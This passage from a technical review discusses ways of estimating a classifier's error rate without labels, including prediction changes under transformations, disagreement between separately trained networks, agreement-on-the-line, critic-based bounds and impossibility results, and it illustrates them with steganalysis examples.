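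Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured both rates on four image collections. They used six mild transformations: a rotation by 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression at quality 75. The table shows their results for ResNet-18, a standard neural network, with a new final layer trained for each collection. The changed-prediction rate is averaged over the six transformations, and the last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

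| Collection | True error rate | Changed-prediction rate | Half the rate | Factor that would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) | 13.6% | 8.8% | 4.4% | 1.5 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs of similar subjects) | 5.2% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 2.0 |
| Intel-Scene (landscapes and streets) | 8.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 4.0 |
| OCTMNIST (scans of the retina) | 37.1% | 8.7% | 4.35% | 4.3 |

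Predictions changed about equally often on CIFAR-10 and OCTMNIST, but the error rate on OCTMNIST was almost three times as high. Kalita and Singh list 28 combinations of network and dataset, and in all of them the error rate is higher than the rate of changed predictions, by a factor of about 1.2 to 6.0. Estimating the error rate as half the rate of changed predictions would therefore have been too low in every case, and no other fixed factor would have worked for all of them.

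### Choosing the transformation and its strength

The estimate also depends on which transformation the analyst picks. Across four networks on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh found that extra contrast changed 2.5% of predictions and JPEG compression changed 21.7%. Halving these rates would give estimates of 1.25% and 10.85% for the same networks, whose average error rate was 13.7%.

How much a transformation alters the pixels is a poor guide to how many predictions it changes. Brightening altered the CIFAR-10 images about twice as much as JPEG compression did, but changed only 2.8% of predictions. The 2-degree rotation left the OCTMNIST scans unchanged. These scans are only 28 pixels wide, so the rotation moves each pixel less than half a pixel horizontally and vertically, and rounding to the nearest pixel restores the original.

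An earlier study had already found that the right choice differs between collections. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, wanted a confidence score for single predictions. They ran the classifier on the image and on transformed copies of it, and averaged the probabilities that it gave to the class it had originally predicted. If $D$ is the set of copies, including the original, and $s_c(x')$ is the probability of that class $c$ for copy $x'$, the score is

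$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} s_c(x').$$

One comparison of transformations ranked predictions by the classifier's confidence on a single transformed copy of each image. Scores ranged from 0, for a ranking that put every error above every correct prediction, to 100, for the reverse. Using a horizontally flipped copy instead of the original lowered the score from 68 to 39 for house numbers, since a mirrored digit is often not a digit, but made almost no difference for the everyday photographs of CIFAR-100. Swapping the colour channels lowered the score from 86 to 63 for CIFAR-100, but by less than a point for house numbers. Shifting the image further generally made the ranking worse.

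They therefore chose a separate set of transformations for each collection, using a small labelled part of it. For the house numbers, averaging over shifted copies raised the grade from 69.0 to 83.9. A user who wanted at most 1% errors among the accepted predictions could then accept the predictions for 56% of the images instead of 17%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the grade rose by only 1.1 to 1.4 points.

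How much a transformation helps also depends on training, because a network trained on many flipped images learns to ignore flips. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained two networks on STL-10, one with flipped copies and one without. Averaging over the original image and its flipped copy improved the grade by 1.4 points for the network trained without flips, but by only about 0.3 points for the network trained with them.

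In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of transformations. They trained five networks separately on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images showing ten kinds of land use, then averaged the networks' probabilities and measured the entropy of the result. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one class and rises as the probability spreads across classes.

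| Transformation | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.076 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0.104 |
| Cutout (blanking out a square) | 0.165 |
| Small blur | 0.557 |
| Noise | 0.650 |
| Medium blur | 0.707 |
| Large blur | 0.752 |

The study's other measures of uncertainty, including disagreement among the five networks, also responded most consistently to medium and large blur. Rotation may have had little effect because a satellite image has no natural right way up.

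These figures measure uncertainty, not changed predictions, and Anumasa and colleagues did not use them to estimate an error rate. They wanted altered images on which to train several classifiers to disagree, so that later disagreement would reveal images unlike the training data. The best transformation for that purpose could be a bad one for estimating error. The five networks together misclassified only 1.6% of ordinary EuroSAT images, so if a large blur changed, say, 20% of their predictions, most of those predictions would have been correct before the blur.

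Kalita and Singh tested stronger transformations on 14 networks trained for CIFAR-10. They scored each prediction by how often its label stayed the same under the six transformations and how little its confidence changed. They measured how well this consistency score separated right predictions from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.903 with the mild transformations and 0.755 with the strongest. The networks' ordinary confidence, which needs no transformed copies, reached 0.920.

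### Learning the relation from labelled sets

Instead of assuming a factor, later methods learn one. The analyst takes a labelled collection and makes many altered versions of it, for example with different amounts of noise or fog. The labels carry over, so the analyst can measure both the error rate and the changed-prediction rate on each version and fit a line

$$\widehat{\text{Err}} = w_0 + w_1 C.$$

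The line is then used to estimate the classifier's error from its inconsistency rate on a new, unlabelled set. Halving the count is the same as setting $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 = 1/2$ in advance.

The best-known evidence for such a relation comes from *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022). They replaced the plain count with a score called effective invariance. The score is $\sqrt{p\,p_t}$ if the network gives an image and its transformed copy the same label, with confidences $p$ and $p_t$, and 0 if the labels differ. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 in the same label give a score of 0.6. The transformations were rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and conversion to greyscale.

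They first compared 150 ImageNet networks on eight test sets, including sketches, artistic renderings and heavily blurred photographs. Networks with higher average scores tended to be more accurate, and the correlation under rotation was between 0.91 and 0.93 on four of the sets (1 is a perfect line). Counting only label changes, or using only average confidence, gave a weaker correlation on the unfamiliar sets.

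An analyst with one classifier needs the relation to hold for a single network across many test sets. Deng and colleagues checked this for six networks on corrupted versions of ImageNet and found correlations above 0.9 in each case. But the corruptions were all artificial, and the study reports correlations, not how far off an estimate from the fitted line would be on data from a new source.

The same three researchers had used a related idea to make actual estimates a year earlier. In *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021) trained a network both to classify an image and to recognise how far it had been rotated. The analyst rotates the images and so knows the right answer to the second task without labels, much as a steganalyst knows that every image has received one more message. Across about 500 altered versions of CIFAR-10, the correlation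 between accuracy on the two tasks was 0.977.

A strong correlation on altered sets did not guarantee a good estimate on a new one. For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of similar photographs, the fitted line predicted 91.89% accuracy, but the true accuracy was 88.15%. The estimated error rate was therefore 8.1%, almost a third below the true rate of 11.9%.

*Scoring Your Prediction on Unseen Data* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2023) compared rotation prediction with other methods on 40 sets related to CIFAR-10. Rotation prediction had a root mean squared error of 7.1 percentage points for one network and 13.4 for another. A line fitted to average confidence had errors of 7.0 and 8.7 points, and the paper's own method, which won a 2023 competition, had errors of 3.2 and 3.7. That method trains a small network on 1,000 altered labelled sets to predict whether each label is right. The network uses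 confidence measures and image properties such as blurriness, but not a count of changed predictions. The final version had an error of 6.4 points on the competition's 100 hidden test sets.

A learned line is also specific to the classifier. *A Generalization Theory based on Independent and Task-Identically Distributed Assumption* (2019) plotted test error against the "prediction changing ratio" for three network designs. The error rose with the ratio, but when the ratio was above 20%, one design had higher error than the other two. Kalita and Singh's retina experiments show how large such differences can be:

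| Network on OCTMNIST | True error rate | Changed-prediction rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained only on retina scans | 24.7% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, then fully retrained | 25.8% | 12.3% |
| MobileNetV2, pretrained on ImageNet, then fully retrained | 26.1% | 18.7% |

The three error rates are almost the same, but the changed-prediction rates differ by a factor of four. An analyst who retrains a classifier would therefore have to refit the line.

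Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects as well as naming them, need a different notion of consistency. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes and then discards most of them. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compares the boxes the detector keeps with the overlapping candidates from before that step, without transforming the test images. When the detector has low confidence in a box but its candidates all lie in nearly the same place, the box probably contains no object, so high consistency here is a sign of failure. A second score measures how many of the overlapping candidates have high confidence, and a high score is a good sign.

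Yoo and colleagues estimate the detector's accuracy from the two scores by fitting a line on corrupted versions of several labelled collections, and they test the line on a collection they left out. They report better estimates than earlier methods for two kinds of detector. This supports learning the relation between the scores and accuracy from labelled data, but it is not evidence about predictions that change under blurring or rotation.

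### What changed predictions add to confidence

If most changed predictions are ones in which the classifier had little confidence anyway, the analyst could skip the transformation and look at the confidence. Kalita and Singh give a mathematical reason to expect this. A network computes a raw score for each class and predicts the class with the highest. Let $\gamma$ be the winner's lead over the runner-up, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes that a transformation makes to the scores. For the prediction to change, some rival has to catch up with the winner, so the changes to those two scores must together cover the lead:

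$$\gamma \le |\Delta_{\text{winner}}| + |\Delta_{\text{rival}}| \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

The last step holds because two numbers whose squares add up to at most $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ have a sum of at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$. For example, if the winner leads by 3, a transformation that lowers its score by 1 and raises the rival's by 1 leaves the prediction unchanged.

A transformation could still reveal errors if it changed the scores of misclassified images more than those of correctly classified ones. Kalita and Singh compared images with similar leads and found that the size of the change separated right from wrong predictions barely better than guessing (0.515, where guessing gives 0.5). Whether a prediction changes therefore depends mostly on its lead, which the analyst can read from the original output. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, the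 share of transformations that kept the label identified errors no better than guessing.

The same weakness appears in accuracy estimates. One established method chooses a confidence threshold on labelled data so that the share of predictions above it equals the accuracy, then uses the share above that threshold on new data as the accuracy estimate. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its estimates were off by 4.9 percentage points on average. When Kalita and Singh replaced confidence with their consistency score, the estimates were off by 12.4 points on average, worse than the 9.1 points for plain average confidence.

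Part of the problem is that a count of changed labels ignores the class probabilities behind them. *TriScore* (2026), which presents a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, makes this criticism and compares the full set of probabilities before and after a flip or a crop. Averaging probabilities over transformed copies, as Bahat and Shakhnarovich did, also keeps more information than a count. In Kalita and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10 networks, such an average scored 0.939 at separating right from wrong predictions, slightly better than the 0.920 for ordinary confidence.

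Changed predictions do help when confidence is misleading. On images with added noise, the networks were far too confident, and a consistency score based on blur alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the lead. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes was probably caused by the noise. But this advantage is hard to use in practice. When Kalita and Singh trained a combined error detector on other kinds of corruption and tested it on noise, adding the consistency measures improved its score by only 0.002.

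Consistency also separated ordinary images from images that an attacker had altered to fool the network, with a score of 0.83 for the smallest alterations. Confidence scored 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attack makes the network confident in the wrong class. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could evade it, but in one test doing so reduced the share of successful attacks from 98% to 6%.

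### Errors that survive every transformation

The method fails most seriously when a classifier relies on a cue that the transformation preserves. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cows from camels by the background, because the cows in its training photographs stood on grass and the camels on sand. When tested on photographs of cows on beaches, it labels nearly all of them "camel". Flipping, cropping or slightly blurring a photograph leaves the sand in place, so the label stays the same. The changed-prediction rate is therefore close to 0% even though the error rate is close to 100%.

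Fitting a line does not solve this if the labelled sets were all altered versions of the training photographs, in which cows still stand on grass. A transformation that removed the background might expose the problem, but the analyst would have to suspect the background first. Even then, a changed prediction would show that the classifier depends on the background, but the original label could still be correct. Deng and colleagues mention a related limitation. Some networks are designed to ignore rotation, so rotating an image would not change their predictions, however accurate they were.

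Unbalanced classes can also produce stable errors. In the OCTMNIST training set, 47% of the scans are normal and only 8% show drusen (deposits under the retina), while the test set has equal numbers of all four classes. Kalita and Singh found that ResNet-18 with a new final layer recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and that its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other labels.

They reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network's error rate on birds and cats rose by 68 percentage points, from 23% to 91%, but the changed-prediction rate for the same images rose by only 5 points, from 13% to 18%.

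On OCTMNIST, correcting the network's scores for the true class shares raised the average share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53% and closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and the consistency score. The correction closed only about 15% of the gap when Kalita and Singh estimated the class shares without labels, by expectation-maximisation. The rest of the gap remains unexplained. Poorly suited pretraining cannot be the whole reason, since a network trained only on retina scans also had a large gap.

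For language models, the equivalent transformation is a paraphrase, which should leave the right answer unchanged. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Rewording the questions usually had only a modest effect on overall accuracy, but models switched between right and wrong answers on up to 23% of the questions or slightly more. Accuracy can stay steady because the rewordings that correct an answer roughly balance those that spoil one. Counting changed answers therefore detects errors that depend on the wording, but misses any question that a model answers wrongly in the same way every time.

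*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases, and found that some of the most consistent models had low accuracy. In the extreme case, a model that always chose the first of four options would be perfectly consistent, but it would be right only about a quarter of the time if the correct answers were evenly spread among the options.

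## Disagreement between separately trained models

An analyst can also train a second classifier, run both on the same unlabelled inputs, and count how often their labels differ. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two neural networks trained by the same procedure disagree about as often as each one is wrong. Their disagreement rate therefore estimates the error rate without being halved.

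The error rates of two networks do not determine how often they disagree. Two networks that each have a 20% error rate never disagree if they make identical mistakes, and they disagree on 40% of inputs if they never err on the same input. In general, the disagreement rate lies between zero and the sum of the two error rates.

### Two networks from one procedure

Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had reported the near-equality in 2020 for classifiers trained on separate datasets, which requires a second set of labelled training data. Jiang and colleagues showed that it roughly holds even when both networks learn from the same images and differ only in their starting weights or in the order of the images. The table gives averages over 100 ResNet-18 networks, with 10,000 training images:

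| What differs between the networks | CIFAR-10 error rate | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error rate | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

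Halving the CIFAR-10 disagreement would give estimates between 15% and 18%, about half the true error rate.

Networks that share their training images disagree less often than they err, by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) gives one possible reason. Copies of a network that learned from the same mislabelled example tend to agree on inputs close to it, so they can make the same mistake. For this reason, two copies trained on separate halves of the data gave a more reliable measure of disagreement than five copies that shared most of their data.

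A single pair of networks also gives a fairly noisy estimate. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, Jiang and colleagues found that one pair's disagreement differed from the error rate by about 11% of that rate on average. Averaging over four pairs reduced the difference to about 3%.

### When disagreement equals error

A simple explanation assumes guessing, as the derivation of the half-count does. Suppose every network labels easy inputs correctly and picks a random class for hard ones. With $K$ classes, a random pick is wrong with probability $(K-1)/K$, and two independent picks differ with the same probability. The probabilities of disagreement and error would then be equal on every input.

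Real networks do not behave this way, because each input's average error across networks would then be either zero or $(K-1)/K$, and Jiang and colleagues found no such split. On many inputs the networks disagree more often than they err, and on many others less often. These differences roughly cancel over the whole set, as unflagged errors and wrongly flagged images do in the half-count.

Here, though, a theorem gives a condition for the cancellation. Let $\tilde h_k(x)$ be the share of a large group of trained networks that choose class $k$ for input $x$. The group is calibrated if these shares match how often each class is correct. For example, of all the images that 80% of the networks label "stego", 80% should be stego images.

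The proof is short for two classes. Take all inputs for which a share $q$ of the networks choose the first class. Two randomly drawn networks disagree on such an input with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

If the group is calibrated, a share $q$ of these inputs belong to the first class, and a randomly drawn network gets them wrong with probability $1-q$. The remaining $1-q$ belong to the second class, and the network gets those wrong with probability $q$. The error rate is therefore $2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. This holds for every value of $q$, so the two rates also match over the whole set. In the example with 80%, both are 32%.

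With more classes, calibration need only hold when all classes are pooled:

$$\frac{\sum_k P\bigl(Y=k,\ \tilde h_k(X)=q\bigr)}{\sum_k P\bigl(\tilde h_k(X)=q\bigr)} = q \quad\text{for every } q.$$

The theorem concerns the average over all pairs of networks, so disagreement and error can still differ for a single pair. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between average disagreement and average error is at most the calibration error, which measures how far the two sides of this equation differ. This bound is loose, allowing a gap of 9.8 points for the CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their starting weights, when the actual gap was 3.0.

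Calibration is sufficient for the average disagreement to equal the average error rate, but it is not necessary. Suppose there are two classes, and 10% of the networks choose the first class on each input in one half of the data, while 20% choose it on each input in the other half. The average disagreement between two networks is then 25%. The average error rate is also 25% if the first class makes up 10% and 20% of the two halves, as calibration requires, but it is still 25% if the first class makes up 25% and 0% of them.

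### The circularity objection

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that the average disagreement on an input is

$$1 - \sum_k \tilde h_k(x)^2,$$

which does not involve the true label. It is the error rate that the networks would have if their own vote shares were the true class probabilities. Suppose 80% of the networks label every image in a batch "stego", so that the average disagreement is 32%. If the images come from an unfamiliar camera and only half of them are stego, the networks' average error rate is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 50\%$. The disagreement is still 32%.

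Kirsch and Gal call the approach circular because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and an analyst with labels could measure the error rate directly. The analyst can do without labels only by assuming that calibration carries over from familiar data, and Kirsch and Gal's experiments suggest that it does not. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration worsened on both datasets as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10.

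Jiang and colleagues accepted the point and added a caveat to their final version after reading a preprint of the critique. They write that needing labels to verify calibration would defeat the purpose of the method, and suggest that analysts can probably assume calibration when the test data resemble the training data.

Some of Kirsch and Gal's results support the estimate. The error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off even as calibration worsened. Disagreement therefore seems to follow error more closely than the calibration theorem can explain.

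### Why only one of the counts needs halving

The half-count and the disagreement estimate need different factors because they detect different shares of guesses. Two networks that guess between two classes disagree half the time, and each is wrong half the time, so their disagreement rate equals their error rate. The consistency filters flag seven guesses in eight, or all of them in the idealised derivation, so flagged images are about twice as common as errors and their count has to be halved.

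The same difference appears without any assumption about guessing. If two networks both have error rate $e$ and are both wrong on a share $J$ of the inputs, the two-classifier identity gives a disagreement rate of $2e - 2J$. Half of this rate equals $e$ only if the networks are never wrong on the same input, while the full rate equals $e$ if they share half of their errors ($J = e/2$).

Calibration implies exactly that amount of sharing. Among inputs for which a share $q$ of networks choose the first class, two networks are both wrong with probability

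$$q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2 = q(1-q),$$

which is half of their error rate of $2q(1-q)$.

| | Half-count | Disagreement between networks |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The image, by one more message | The network, by its random choices in training |
| Share of two-class guesses it counts | Seven in eight, or all in the derivation | Half |
| Factor | One half | One |
| Errors it misses | Those whose four outputs are consistent | Those that both networks make |
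| Highest estimate with two classes | 50% | 50%, averaged over pairs |

The last row holds for disagreement because $2q(1-q)$ is never above one half. On the BOWS2 covers, the HILL detector's error rate was 89.2%, so the average disagreement between similarly trained networks would also have been far below the error rate.

### Disagreement on unfamiliar data

Jiang and colleagues tested their estimate on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained networks on one style and tested them on another. These are some of the results for networks pretrained on ImageNet:

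| Training images | Test images | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Photographs | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Cartoons | Photographs | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

The estimate is very good in the first three rows and useless in the last two. Networks trained on photographs mostly make the same mistakes on cartoons. On average, two of them disagree on only 21.0% of the cartoons, so each is wrong where the other is right on at most half of that, 10.5%. Given their error rate, both must be wrong on at least 56.7%. Disagreement alone cannot distinguish this case from cartoon-trained networks tested on art, which disagree slightly more but have less than half the error rate.

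A wider comparison comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, who proposed the confidence-threshold method described in the previous section. The table shows how far each method was off on average, in percentage points:

| Test data | Disagreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 6.6 | 3.9 |
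| Digits from collections other than MNIST | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Objects of familiar classes but new subtypes (Entity-30) | 23.2 | 10.6 |
| The same for non-living objects (Nonliving-26) | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold method also needs only one network. But neither method works well on new subtypes, such as a dog breed missing from the training photographs.

### Agreement-on-the-line

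Disagreement can still be useful on unfamiliar data if the analyst looks at how it changes instead of treating it as the error rate. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted many networks' accuracy on a new dataset against their accuracy on a familiar one, and did the same for the agreement between each pair of networks. For some datasets, the accuracies fell on a straight line. In those cases the agreements did too, and the two lines were nearly the same.

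The lines are straight only after a probit transformation, written $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, it turns 50% into 0 and 95% into 1.645. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Collect several networks for the same task.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on the familiar data and on the new data, which requires no labels.
3. Fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$ to the transformed agreement rates.
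4. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled familiar data, and use the line to estimate its accuracy on the new data:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + b.$$

For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore has an estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 of $\Phi(0.857 \times 1.645 - 0.205)$, or 88.6%. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

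A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new data and requires at least three networks. The table compares the average error of this version with that of plain agreement, which treats the agreement rate as the accuracy. The second column shows how well a line fits the agreement rates, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| New data | Fit of the agreement line ($R^2$) | Average error of the refined version, in points | Average error of plain agreement, in points |
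|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another recollected version | 0.996 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Tissue from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

An analyst can check the fit of the agreement line without labels, and the poor fit in the last two rows correctly suggests that the estimates there are unreliable. But the method also assumes that the accuracies follow the same line, which only labels can confirm. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement line fits almost perfectly, but its slope differs from the accuracy line's by more than chance would explain, and the estimates are worse.

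The match between the lines has been observed in neural networks but not proven. Baek and colleagues found that it fails for other classifiers, including random forests and nearest-neighbour methods. A steganalyst might therefore try it with SRNet or EfficientNet, but has less reason to trust it for the ensemble classifiers used in most of the 2019 tests. The networks can also be versions of a single network saved during training, which gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on a re-collected version of ImageNet.

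### Training models to disagree

If two networks share too many mistakes, an analyst can train the second to avoid the first's labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues do this in rounds in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021). They train a group of models and mark the test inputs on which the group mostly disagrees with the original classifier. They give each marked input a provisional label that differs from the classifier's, then train a new group with an objective that mildly favors continued disagreement on those inputs. After several rounds, the estimated error rate is the share of test inputs that are marked.

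Their guarantee depends on three conditions:

- The models are nearly always right where the original classifier is right.
- They mostly disagree with it on inputs that are already marked.
- On its other errors, they are either right or disagree among themselves.

The first condition limits false alarms. Suppose the models are wrong on 2% of the inputs that the classifier gets right, and the procedure marks an input when fewer than 80% of the models agree with the classifier. The procedure then falsely marks an input only if more than a fifth of the models are wrong on it, which can happen for at most 10% of the inputs that the classifier gets right.

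The third condition is the riskiest, since it rules out mistakes the whole group shares with the classifier. The PACS networks trained on photographs would violate it on cartoons, unless the new training made them much more diverse. Chen and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across 59 tasks. On iWildCam, one version of their method reduced the estimation error by at least 70%.

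For an analyst who would rather overestimate the error than underestimate it, an upper limit may be more useful. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a "critic", a simple model that agrees with the classifier as much as possible on familiar data and disagrees as much as possible on new data. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the classifier's error rate on familiar data, and let $D_{\text{old}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ be the critic's rates of disagreement with it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on the new data satisfies

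$$e_{\text{new}} \le e_{\text{old}} + D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}} + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{old}} + 4n_{\text{new}})\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ are the sample sizes.

Suppose the classifier's error rate on familiar data is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of that data and 24% of the new data. The first three terms give 25%. With $\delta = 0.01$, the last term, which allows for sampling error, adds 10.7 percentage points for samples of 1,000, the usual size in the 2019 steganalysis tests, and 3.4 for samples of 10,000.

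The bound assumes that moving to the new data increases the classifier's disagreement with the true labels by no more than it increases the classifier's disagreement with the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg defend this by arguing that the critic is trained to make the classifier fail, whereas nobody chooses the true labels for that purpose. But they note that the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error.

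They tested the method on 11 image benchmarks. These are the results for ordinary training methods:

| Method | Average difference from the true error rate, in points | Tests in which it did not underestimate the error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 | 30% |
| Critic | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

The critic's error estimates are less accurate than the threshold method's but almost never too low. The critic does worse with networks trained to represent familiar and new inputs similarly, because this training removes the differences the critic uses. For those networks, the bound held in only 75% of tests.

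### Confidence, dispersity and a few labels

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) instead evaluates and ranks models without labels by combining their confidence with their dispersity, or how widely their predictions spread over the classes. Low dispersity can reveal a failure that high confidence would hide, such as a network confidently assigning nearly every input to one class.

Unbalanced classes make dispersity harder to interpret. On the balanced BOWS2 set, the HILL detector labelled 94% of the images "stego", and the low dispersity would have correctly indicated failure. On the all-stego set, it labelled 98.6% of them "stego", so dispersity was even lower, but the error rate was only 1.4%. An analyst has to know the approximate class distribution before treating low dispersity as a sign of failure.

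Shanmugam and colleagues avoid this requirement by using a few labels to learn the class shares. Across tasks in healthcare, content moderation, chemistry and text classification, their method reduced the estimation error by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labelled examples alone, and 2.4 compared with the next best method. They also prove that the error shrinks as the analyst adds classifiers or unlabelled data.

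Known relations between inputs can expose some shared mistakes without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests pairs of models on pairs of statements, exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both statements, they have accepted the same false statement without ever disagreeing. Like re-embedding, this method checks predictions against a relation the analyst knows in advance. On three text datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements both models accepted were false, and counting contradictions gave lower limits of 2% to 11%. These are only lower limits because two models can accept the same false statement without contradicting themselves.

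### Two worlds with the same data

Garg and colleagues prove that no label-free method can work for every kind of change in the data. Even an analyst who knows everything about the labelled training data and has unlimited unlabelled test data cannot determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier without an assumption that fixes the probability of each label given the input. If two sets of probabilities both fit what the analyst knows, some classifier will have a different accuracy under each. Estimating accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

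Two standard assumptions can give different error estimates for the same unlabelled images, and which assumption is true cannot be determined from the images alone. Suppose a detector misclassifies 10% of covers and 30% of stego images on a balanced training source, where it labels 40% of the images "stego". On a new set of 1,000 images, it labels 600 "stego". If only the class shares have changed, five sixths of the new images are stego and the error rate is 26.7%. If instead each label is as reliable as before, 12.5% of the "stego" labels and 25% of the "cover" labels are wrong, and the error rate is 17.5%.

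A more extreme example uses the invented feature from earlier sections, with boundaries at 12 and 16. The analyst has 1,000 test images and can measure only this feature:

| Images | Value | Detector's label | Truth in world A | Truth in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | "cover" | Covers from the familiar camera | Stego images from a camera that subtracts 4 |
| 500 | 14 | "stego" | Stego images from the familiar camera | Covers from a camera that adds 4 |

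The classes are balanced in both worlds, and the detector gives the same labels in both, but its error rate is 0% in world A and 100% in world B. A second detector trained on the same data would probably agree with the first in both worlds. A critic could not disagree with the detector, because the test values are the same as the training values. One correctly labelled test image would distinguish the two worlds.

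Re-embedding does not help either. It moves the values to 14 and 18 in both worlds, all the outputs are consistent, and the half-count is 0%. To conclude that the detector is accurate, the analyst has to assume that there are no unflagged errors, so any image the classifier cannot classify must produce contradictory outputs. This assumption excludes world B, where every error is unflagged. The BOWS2 covers partly resembled world B, since 89 of the 500 were both misclassified and unflagged.
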